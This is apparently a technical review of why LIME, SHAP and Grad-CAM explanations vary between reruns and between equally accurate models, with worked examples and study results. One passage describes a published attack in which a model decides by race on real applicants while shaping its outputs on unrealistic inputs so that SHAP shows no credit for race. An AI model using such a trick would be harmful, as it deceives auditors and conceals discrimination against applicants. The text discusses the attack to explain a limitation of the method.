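Because the model always returns the same output for the same input, r reflects how far the model departs from a weighted sum, not measurement noise. The model may depart from one because, for instance, income matters only in combination with age. LIME's noise therefore depends on the model as well as on N. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times with 5,000 samples on one input from each of three medical datasets. The Jaccard distance between the selected features (one minus intersection over union) averaged 9% to 18% for random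 forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also found that LIME's stability depends strongly on the type of classifier. An experimenter who compares several kinds of model should therefore estimate the rerun noise for each one separately.

Without such an estimate, readers can mistake noise for a real effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much LIME's scores changed when binned values replaced numerical ones. The scores changed in all six conditions, but only two of these changes were larger than those in a rerun with nothing altered.

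### Feature selection, kernel width and segments

The lasso adds instability of its own. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) show this in *S-LIME* with the model x1 + 0.75·x2 + 0.7·x3. Since r is zero here, least squares on all three features would recover the weights exactly. But with 1,000 samples, the lasso picked x3 before x2 in about 20% of runs, which would change an explanation limited to two features. When there are few features, it is safer to fit all of them and then pick the top k.

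The kernel width involves a trade-off. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. If the squared distance is the number of switches that are off, an altered input with half its switches off still has a weight of 0.41 at this width, and one with all of them off has 0.17. The default neighbourhood is thus very wide. A narrower kernel is more local, but fewer samples have an appreciable weight. *GLIME* (2023) derives a number of samples that is enough for a given precision, and this number contains the factor exp(4/σ²). Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. (This is an upper bound, so LIME may need far fewer samples in practice.)

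Rerunning LIME does not reveal some errors caused by the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, which is equally sensitive to both features. At a kernel width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2. At a width of 0.53, the score for x2 was zero, but the score for x1 was not. Using more samples at that width would only make LIME omit x2 more consistently.

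For images, LIME's result also depends on how the software divides the picture into segments. Studies of rerun noise usually hold this division fixed, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does in its definition of consistency. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with fixed segments and measured agreement by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.889, which is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 between runs. This figure covers only the ten segments with the highest average scores, and noise is more likely to reorder the weaker ones. Two variants that fill hidden segments with generated image content instead of grey scored 0.852 and 0.723. Changing the segments changes the features themselves, so a comparison between models should use the same segments of each image for every model.

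### Repairs for explainer variation

DLIME, Zafar and Khan's deterministic version of LIME, uses training records instead of random samples. It divides the training data into clusters, finds the cluster of the record nearest to the input, and fits a linear regression to that cluster. Reruns agree perfectly because nothing is random. But the regression may be poor. Zafar and Khan split each of their three datasets into two clusters, so the neighbourhoods were very broad. The hepatitis regressions also had little data to fit, with about 20 features and an average of only 32 training records per cluster (64 in total). *ITL-LIME* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also found perfect agreement for DLIME but lower fidelity than for its own method.

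S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the random samples but decides how many to draw. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, a statistical test checks whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than sampling error would explain. If not, S-LIME increases the number of samples from n to

n′ = n·(z_α/z_p)²,

where z_α and z_p are the normal quantiles for the chosen significance level and the observed p-value. At a level of 0.05, a p-value of 0.20 means 3.8 times as many samples. A cap stops the process when two features are practically tied.

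Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs per patient. Over 50 patients, the average Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.34 for LIME with 1,000 samples and 0.99 for S-LIME with up to 100,000. On breast cancer data, the index rose only from 0.80 with LIME to 0.84 with S-LIME, which was capped at 10,000 samples. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the test from the effect of the extra samples, and plain LIME might do as well with 100,000. S-LIME's advantage is that the user does not have to guess how many samples are enough.

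BayLIME is meant for cases where more queries are too expensive. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) combine LIME's estimate with a prior, an expectation formed beforehand, for example from explanations of similar inputs. For a single feature and equally weighted samples, the score is

λ/(λ + αwn) · prior + αwn/(λ + αwn) · LIME's estimate,

where λ is the confidence in the prior, α the precision of the samples, w their kernel weight and n their number. With 100 samples and w = 1, the prior contributes a sixth of the score if λ/α is 20 and two thirds if it is 200.

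BayLIME's prior is the same in every run, so giving it more weight reduces the noise. On Boston house prices, LIME's consistency was very low with fewer than about 200 samples. Informative priors raised it, but BayLIME without prior knowledge was no more consistent than LIME. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior may make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They also tested two networks with planted triggers, small patterns that force a wrong answer, and took the prior from a tool that detects them. The overlap between the explanation and the true trigger rose from 0.385 to 0.406 in one network and from 0.599 to 0.637 in the other.

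*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices that measure the noise rather than reduce it. The Variables Stability Index is the average top-k overlap between runs. The Coefficients Stability Index puts a 95% confidence interval around each score and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. On Italian loan data, both indices detected the instability caused by a poor choice of kernel width and regression penalty.

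The Coefficients Stability Index can be near 100% even if the scores aren't close. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the intervals are correct, this happens in about 0.6% of pairs, whether each run uses 100 samples or 100,000. Experimenters should therefore also report the standard deviation of the scores.

*OptiLIME* (2020) uses these indices to search for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanations while still fitting the model acceptably near the input. This is useful for explaining one model, but when comparing several, tuning the width separately for each would add differences that come from the kernel, so all the models should share one width.

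In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) give each score a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability. Their method also works for Kernel SHAP, which fits the same kind of regression with different weights. For a defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals overlapped at 100 samples, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. At 2,000 samples, the defendant's sex clearly came first. The total number of samples needed for a 95% interval that extends W on either side of the score is about

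N = 4s²/(π̄·(W/1.96)²),

where π̄ is the average kernel weight and s² the weighted mean squared gap between the model and the fitted sum. With the figures from the table above (s = 0.2 and π̄ = 1), W = 0.02 requires about 1,540 samples.

The formula assumes that the fit gets worse with distance from the input. If the fit is equally bad everywhere and half the samples have almost no weight, the interval is too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. A few reruns are a useful check. Slack and colleagues report explanations 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP, but they define stability as how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not as agreement between reruns.

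### Why equally accurate models get different scores

These repairs address explainer variation but not model variation. Zhou and colleagues applied S-LIME to a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network, all more than 90% accurate on the breast cancer data. Repeated runs on the same model agreed much better than with LIME, but the support vector machine and the neural network had different top features. Zhou and colleagues also expect top features to differ between networks of the same design trained from different starting weights.

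Much of the variation between models arises on inputs unlike any in the training data. LIME samples each tabular feature independently of the others, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists as a limitation. In the earlier example, x1 and x2 are always equal, but LIME creates records in which they differ, and models such as 2·x1 and 2·x2 give different predictions on those records. Garreau and von Luxburg's closed-form result shows that LIME's score for each feature in a linear model is proportional to the feature's weight. The factor is the same for x1 and x2 because their values are the same. LIME's scores are therefore in the same ratios as the SHAP values in that example, and more samples only make the differences between the models clearer.

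Something similar can happen with images. Photographs with half their segments painted grey hardly ever occur in training data, so training does little to make networks agree on them. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty ResNets varied in accuracy on pixelated photographs, which suggests how much networks can differ on unusual images.

Two of the repairs, DLIME and BayLIME, can also reduce the variation between different models' explanations, but they do so by making the explanations less faithful. DLIME uses only training records, where x1 and x2 are equal, so it cannot distinguish the model 2·x1 from the model 2·x2. BayLIME pulls the scores of all models towards the prior. If the models share a prior that contributes two thirds of the score, a real difference of 0.3 between two models' scores shrinks to 0.1.

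### How averaging can hide differences between models

Plain LIME can also make different models look alike, because it fits one weighted sum to a whole neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg's equations show how. With unlimited samples and no penalty, the model enters them only through weighted averages of its outputs. In their setting, the equations for any model reduce to

score of feature j = average output with switch j on − average output with switch j off,

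where both averages use the kernel weights. The difference between two models' scores is then the score that LIME would give to the difference between their outputs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME's scores are linear in the model for text as well. Wherever one model's output is sometimes above and sometimes below the other's, the differences partly cancel.

The outputs of two single-feature models, A(x) = x and B(x) = x + 0.2·sin(20x), never differ by more than 0.2, but B is five times as steep as A at x = 0. Suppose we fit a straight line to each model, without binning the feature, using normally distributed samples around x = 0.

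| Standard deviation of the samples | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.43 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the widest neighbourhood, LIME gives the models the same explanation. That is reasonable for someone who wants the general trend, but misleading for an applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. Averaging does not remove steady differences, such as the one between 2·x1 and 2·x2.

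Averaging may also be why LIME gave nearly all 27 red wine models the same top feature. Repeating the comparison with narrower kernels and enough samples to keep the rerun noise low would test this. If the explanations then differ by more than the noise, the models differ close to the input. The test is less reliable for decision trees and forests, because *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), also by Garreau and von Luxburg, shows that LIME can produce misleading artifacts for models that divide the input space into regions.

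## SHAP: how it works and why it varies

SHAP queries a model on altered versions of one input, as LIME does, but unlike LIME it estimates a quantity with an exact definition, the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. A given model, input and set of background data have only one correct result. SHAP explanations still vary between reruns because much of the software relies on random samples. They also vary between equally accurate models, partly because the calculation uses the models' outputs for inputs that never occur in the data.

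### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating the features as players in a game. A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known. In the version that SHAP software usually computes, the value of a coalition is

v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over all background rows z,

that is, the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input x and the other features take theirs from the background data. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of what i adds to each coalition of other features:

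φ_i = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. If the features join one at a time in random order, the weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S join before i.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a credit model predicts a 10% risk of default for customers with no debts and a steady job, 30% for those with debts only, 20% for those with a new job only, and 70% for those with both. Debts alone add 20 percentage points, a new job alone adds 10, and the combination adds another 30. Suppose also that the applicant has both, and the background data consist of one customer with neither.

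| Order of joining | Added by debts | Added by new job |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| New job first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 35 | 25 |

The two scores add up to 60 percentage points, the difference between the applicant's 70% and the background customer's 10%. Each feature's score is its own effect plus half of the interaction between the two features.

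Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this uniqueness does not carry over to explanations. The theorem takes v as given, but there are several ways to derive v from a model, and they can produce very different scores.

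### Exact and random estimators

The formula requires the value of every coalition. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, and twenty form more than a million.

Kernel SHAP turns the formula into a regression like LIME's. Each coalition is a row of on-off switches, v(S) is the outcome, and the fitted weights are the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

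π(S) = (d − 1)/(C(d, |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|)),

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has 0.0014. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, so the fit must match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. In the credit example, this means minimising (20 − φ₁)² + (10 − φ₂)² under the condition that φ₁ + φ₂ = 60, which again gives 35 and 25.

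Kernel SHAP is exact if it evaluates every coalition. With many features, it evaluates a random sample of coalitions, so the scores vary between runs even if the background data stay the same.

Permutation SHAP adds the features in a random order, records the change in output at each step, and repeats this in the reverse order. In the credit example, the two passes are the two rows of the table, so a single pair gives the exact scores. According to the SHAP documentation, one pair is enough for every model whose interactions involve at most two features. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves this result and extends it to Kernel SHAP with coalitions sampled in pairs. Larger interactions still cause random variation. Suppose an effect appears only once three features have all been added. In each pass, the last of the three gets all the credit, so one pair of passes splits the credit between the first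 and the last and gives the middle one none. Each feature gets a third only when the scores are averaged over many orders.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to avoid going through the coalitions one by one. A forest's output is a sum or average of its trees' outputs, so its SHAP values are the same sum or average of the trees' SHAP values. The interventional variant of TreeSHAP computes v(S) from background rows as above, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a formal proof of how it works. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the path-dependent variant averages the two branches, weighting each by the number of training records that went that way, so it uses no background rows.

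| Estimator | Works on | Exact for a given background | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any model | If it evaluates all coalitions | Sampled coalitions, sampled background |
| Permutation SHAP | Any model | If interactions involve at most two features, or if it goes through all orders | Sampled orders, sampled background |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Tree models | Always | Sampled background |
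| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Tree models | Not applicable, since it uses different coalition values | None |

For small problems, the choice between Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP makes no difference. According to the R package documentation on RDocumentation, their exact versions give identical results, and both are fast with up to eight features.

### Background data

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction for the background data, so changing the background data changes the difference being divided. The table shows the credit applicant's scores for four backgrounds. The last background includes all the bank's customers. Of these, 40% have neither debts nor a new job, 40% have both, 10% have only debts and 10% have only a new job.

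| Background | Average prediction | Debts | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with neither | 10% | 35 | 25 |
| Customers with debts only | 30% | 0 | 40 |
| Customers with a new job only | 20% | 50 | 0 |
| All customers | 37% | 19 | 14 |

All four rows are correct. The applicant differs from customers with debts and a steady job only in having a new job, so against that background SHAP gives the new job all the credit. Because SHAP values depend on the background data, a report that doesn't name that data is incomplete.

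Using all the training records as the background is slow, so most users draw a random sample, which adds noise. With several background rows, each score is the average of the scores for the single rows (for debts, 0.4 × 35 + 0.1 × 50 = 19), and its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. If the bank draws 25 customers at random, the new job wrongly outranks debts in about 10% of samples. With 100 customers, it does so in fewer than 1%. But if the true scores were one point apart instead of five, with the same spread, about 31% of 100-customer samples would give the wrong order.

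TreeSHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023). Whether that is enough depends on how close the SHAP scores are to each other.

### Correlated features

At the bank, debts and new jobs tend to occur together, so the value of the coalition that contains only debts depends on how the calculation fills in job status. The marginal treatment, used so far, draws it from all customers, half of whom have a new job, so v is 50%. The conditional treatment draws it from customers with debts, 80% of whom have a new job, so v is 62%. For the coalition that contains only the new job, v is 45% under the marginal treatment and 60% under the conditional one. The applicant's scores are then 19 for debts and 14 for the new job under the marginal treatment, and 17.5 and 15.5 under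 the conditional one. The conditional scores are closer together because each feature also gets credit for the information it provides about the other.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, assuming that the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal averages are correct and the conditional definition is wrong. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of how the features affect one another in the real world. Changing one input by hand leaves the others as they were, so the others should keep their marginal distribution. Conditional averages also reflect what one input reveals about the others, as when learning that a customer has debts changes what one should expect about their job. If a model returns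 x1 and ignores x2, but the two are always equal in the data, conditional averages give x2 half the credit, as in the earlier example of duplicated features.

This argument is convincing if the aim is to explain what a program does with its inputs. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests add little support, because they measure errors against each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value of a linear model.

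Sundararajan and Najmi found a more practical problem with conditional averages. The obvious way to compute them is to average the model's output over the training records that share the known values. If each of the applicant's values is unique, as often happens with continuous measurements, only the applicant's own record matches. Every coalition except the empty one then has the same value, so all features get equal scores. They fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten features in a diabetes dataset. The other seven still got nonzero conditional scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Such explanations would look perfectly consistent across models with the same predictions but carry no information about how the models work.

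Better estimates of the conditional averages need assumptions about how the features are distributed. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) offers several such assumptions, including a normal distribution. Its estimates avoid the problem of unique values, but they depend on a model of the data as well as the model being explained.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values are right in general. They favour marginal values when a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. They fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. That was bound to happen in a logistic regression,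 because a feature's marginal SHAP value is the amount by which the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. Even so, the experiment shows how poorly conditional values can serve an applicant who wants a different decision.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for conditional values with a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A biologist doesn't care which gene the lasso picked, since many other models may represent the biology equally well. Another solution is to keep marginal values but fit a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, such as the elastic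 net, a relative of the lasso.

Conditional SHAP values can be nonzero even for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, yet body mass index still had a sizeable conditional value because it is correlated with other features. An auditor could use this to look for proxies of a sensitive feature such as race, but a sizeable value does not show that the model uses the feature itself.

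### When two models get the same scores

Filom and colleagues note that exact marginal and conditional SHAP values depend only on a model's input-output function, a property called implementation invariance. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same SHAP values for the same background data, even if their weights differ. If exact SHAP values change after retraining while the background data stay the same, the function must have changed.

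The difference between two models' SHAP scores is limited by how much their outputs differ. SHAP values are linear in the model, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's gives the SHAP scores for the difference between their outputs. If the outputs never differ by more than one percentage point on the inputs that SHAP queries, no score can differ by more than two points. If the models also give the applicant the same output and have the same average output over the background, the differences between their scores sum to zero. The scores then differ only in how the same total is divided among the features, as with the models 2·x1 and 2·x2.

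Models that agree on real data can still have different marginal scores, because most of the inputs SHAP queries are not real records. With ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions combine some of the applicant's values with some of a background customer's. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that a model can match the true function on all realistic inputs and still have drastically different marginal SHAP values. They describe an attack in which a model decides on real applicants solely by a sensitive feature such as race, but behaves differently on the unrealistic combinations so that its SHAP values assign no credit to race.

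This does not affect conditional values, because they use only realistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which fills in absent features as the marginal treatment does but discards combinations that a separate classifier labels unrealistic. They found that it was much less sensitive to correlations than conditional values are. However, if two features are always equal and the model ignores one of them, ManifoldShap still gives that feature credit, because combinations in which the two differ are unrealistic. No method that queries models only on realistic inputs can distinguish between models that differ only on unrealistic ones.

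Such differences may not matter to a bank if its future applicants resemble its past ones. They become important if, for example, a recession weakens the correlation between debts and new jobs, so that previously rare combinations of the two become common.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks implementation invariance. Suppose two decision trees compute the credit model exactly, but one splits on debts first and the other on the new job first. For the coalition that contains only debts, the first tree follows the branch for customers with debts and averages over them, which gives the conditional value of 62%. The second tree has to average over all customers at its first split, which gives the marginal value of 50%. For the coalition that contains only the new job, the first tree gives the marginal value and the second gives the conditional value.

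| Method | Tree | Debts | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Either | 19 | 14 |
| Conditional | Either | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Path-dependent | Splits on debts first | 25 | 8 |
| Path-dependent | Splits on new job first | 11.5 | 21.5 |

The trees make the same prediction for every customer, but the feature with the largest path-dependent score is different in each tree. Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair in which the top feature differed over a non-negligible part of the data. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), one feature has a positive score in one tree and a negative score in the other. Researchers who compare retrained forests should therefore use the interventional variant. With the path-dependent variant, they cannot tell whether a changed score reflects a change in the forest's predictions or only in the arrangement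 of its splits.

Deep SHAP, the version for neural networks that Ley and colleagues used, has a similar weakness. It computes SHAP values for small components of a network and combines them layer by layer into approximate values for the whole network, so its results can depend on how the network arranges the computation. Checking that the values have converged does not rule out this dependence.

### Reruns and retraining on four datasets

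Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary. They used four main datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (boosted trees), a standard neural network, and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data). German Credit (988 records, 16 features) and Diabetes (392 records, 8 features) are small datasets. The other two are larger. ACS Income contains census data from Virginia (45,960 records, 8 features), and Give Me Some Credit concerns serious payment delinquency (45,000 records, 10 features).

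Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows for each explanation. To measure explainer variation, they kept the trained model fixed and changed the explainer seed, which controls the choice of background rows. To measure model variation, they kept the explainer seed fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. For each type of variation, they did five runs and compared all ten pairs of runs for every test record.

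The table shows how often the top feature changed when Kernel SHAP was rerun on an unchanged FT-Transformer model. CTE (Compress Then Explain) picks background rows to represent the training data as closely as possible.

| Dataset | Run pairs with different top features, random background | Run pairs with different top features, CTE | Records whose top feature changed at least once in five runs, random background |
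|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, an applicant who asked twice for the main reason behind the same prediction would have had a 43% chance of getting two different answers. Kernel SHAP evaluated all 1,024 coalitions on this dataset, so nearly all of the difference must come from the choice of background rows. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features' scores are small and close together, in which case a small error can reorder them. The dataset is also imbalanced, with only 6.7% of people seriously delinquent, but the experiment does not show that this causes the instability.

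Repeated SHAP runs agree more often when the background has more rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 random rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, the disagreement almost disappeared when all 313 training records served as the background, as expected when Kernel SHAP evaluates every coalition. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of the pairs still differed for the two neural models with the full background. Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions there, so the remaining disagreement comes from sampling coalitions. People use small backgrounds to save computing time. Even with 100 rows, a single run over the 9,000 test records of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

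Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit confident predictions had the less stable ones for several types of model, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. The German applicant from the first section, whose two explanations had no top-three feature in common, was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the German dataset, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

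Changing how SHAP treats absent features did not make the reruns agree either. With conditional estimates on Diabetes, the top features differed in 5.2% of run pairs for FT-Transformer and 5.8% for the standard network. With marginal estimates, they differed in 7.1% and 9.0%. The gap may be due to the conditional estimator using all the training records, while the marginal one used only 100.

The same explanations looked stable when judged by Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between each pair of explanations with a threshold derived from randomly allocated scores. The share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in the main comparison. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, between 10% and 65% of pairs exceeded the corresponding threshold for the top three features, depending on the model and on how the background rows were chosen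 (excluding K-Means).

Part of this contrast arises because the Euclidean test was far more lenient than the test for the top three features. For ten features, the Euclidean threshold is about 0.125, while explanations with random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those with the full background. In the top-three test, replacing a single feature is enough to exceed the threshold. The changes in the top feature don't depend on any threshold, though, and they confirm that explanations a small distance apart can rank features differently.

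K-Means, a common way to reduce the background data, groups the training records into clusters and uses one typical record for each. It made scores much more consistent between reruns, but they were often far from the scores computed with the full background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance from the full-background explanation was 0.026 to 0.051, three to eight times as large as with random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from those for the full background in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random rows.

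Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, since a compressed background changes what an applicant is compared with. But a user who wants a comparison with the bank's actual customers gets a different one, even if the result is repeatable. The figures for neural networks are less reliable than those for trees. The runs with sampled and full backgrounds were separate, and the outputs reconstructed from their SHAP values differed by up to 0.216 for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, so the runs may have differed in more than the background.

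Model variation was generally larger than explainer variation on the two small datasets, with exceptions for some models, and explainer variation was larger on the two large ones. Dataset size is a plausible reason, because training on a small dataset can produce a wider range of models. But there were only four datasets, and they also differed in subject and class balance, so size may not be the reason.

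The experiment also did not control all the randomness. When Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, the seed setting had no effect, and Hwang and colleagues could not confirm that they controlled Permutation SHAP's internal randomness. The German Credit figures for model variation therefore include some explainer noise and overstate how much of the variation comes from the model. The Diabetes result does not have this problem, but it rests on 79 test records. Because the group did not run every explainer seed on every model, the variance split described earlier is not possible.

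On the large datasets, the explainer contributes more variation than retraining when explanations use 100 background rows. Explainer variation shrinks as the number of background rows grows, but the real differences between retrained models remain, so with enough rows retraining would eventually contribute more.

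## Grad-CAM and attention maps: how they work and why they vary

SHAP's explanations vary partly because its background data vary. Grad-CAM and attention maps use no background data or random sampling, so with dropout switched off, a rerun on the same network and input gives the same map, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. Any larger difference between two networks' maps for the same input must come from the networks, which may differ only in their intermediate values and not in their outputs.

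### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a pointed ear, appears in each cell of the grid. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the channels of one layer into a heatmap for a chosen class:

α_k = (1/Z)·Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σ α_k·A_k)

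Here A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. The score y is the network's output for the class before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) measures how much the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all cells to get one weight per channel, multiplies each channel by its weight and adds up the results. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero.

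Suppose a layer has two cells and two channels, and the class is "cat". The channel for pointed ears has activations (3, 1) and a mean gradient of 0.5. The channel for floppy ears has activations (0, 4) and a mean gradient of −0.25. The sum of the activations, weighted by these gradients, is (1.5, −0.5). Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the map is (1.5, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because cells with negative values are likely to belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without it.

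The software then usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Rescaling hides how strong the evidence was, so a network with weak evidence for "cat" can produce the same heatmap as one with strong evidence.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. It also locates objects fairly well. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest region that exceeded 15% of the map's maximum and compared it with the object's true position. The error rate, which also counts wrong classes, was 56.5% for the top prediction of the network VGG-16, compared with 61.1% for maps based on pixel gradients.

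Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that many methods in this family treat locating an object as explaining a prediction. If the user asks about a flower and the photograph shows a cat but no flower, a good explanation should not highlight the cat. The distinction also matters for stability, because maps that always cover the main object will agree across networks even if the networks rely on different parts of it.

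### The layer and the grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between detecting whole object parts and preserving their locations. In ResNets, they found that maps from shallower layers were much worse at distinguishing classes. An experimenter should therefore choose the layer before looking at any results and use the same one for all retrained copies of a network.

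The last convolutional layer of VGG has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the top 10% of scores is about five cells. Each of those cells that differs between two maps lowers their top-k overlap by 0.2. A cell's activation also depends on a larger part of the image than the square it covers, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the network used the pixels directly underneath.

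### Same outputs, different heatmaps

Grad-CAM is model-specific because it needs activations and gradients from a particular layer. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* likewise describes the Grad-CAM family as tied to convolutional classifiers. People sometimes call Grad-CAM model-agnostic because Selvaraju and colleagues present it as applicable to any convolution-based network without changes or retraining.

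A small example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the chosen layer has one channel with two cells. Network 1 computes its score by subtracting the second cell from the first. Network 2 does the same subtraction one layer earlier, puts the result in the first cell and zero in the second, then adds the two cells.

| | Activations | Gradients | Score | Mean gradient | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
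| Network 1 | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | Blank |
| Network 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (2, 0) |

If the layer can store negative numbers, the two networks return the same score for every image, so their exact SHAP values would be identical. But Grad-CAM gives Network 1 a blank map, because the positive and negative gradients cancel when it averages them. For Network 2, it highlights the first cell.

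The variant HiResCAM avoids the cancellation by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Before ReLU, this gives (3, −1) for Network 1 and (2, 0) for Network 2, and each pair adds up to the score of 2. Cai proves that these products are the cells' Shapley values under a linear approximation of the rest of the network. The products still differ between the networks because the cells contain different quantities.

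Many networks, including ResNets, average each channel over the whole grid just before the final layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it loses no information, and Cai shows that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. The blank map in the example can therefore arise in networks like VGG, whose later layers treat each cell differently, but not at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet.

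Even there, the map depends on how the network arranges its computation, because a channel's average doesn't depend on where in the grid the channel is active. If a retrained network shifted all its final activations one cell to the right, and none fell off the edge, its scores would stay the same but the bright spot would move by 32 pixels on a 7 by 7 grid.

Some internal differences between networks don't change the Grad-CAM map. Retraining usually puts the learned patterns in a different order, but Grad-CAM adds up all the channels, so their order doesn't matter. If one network has activations ten times as large as another's and output weights a tenth as large, its gradients are also a tenth as large, so multiplying activations by gradients gives the same result.

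Grad-CAM maps can also vary because of the choice of score. Suppose one network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, and a second network adds the activation of a grass channel to both scores. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so both networks assign "cat" a probability of 88%. But grass raises the second network's score for "cat", so its Grad-CAM map for "cat" highlights the grass. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain what is added equally to both scores.

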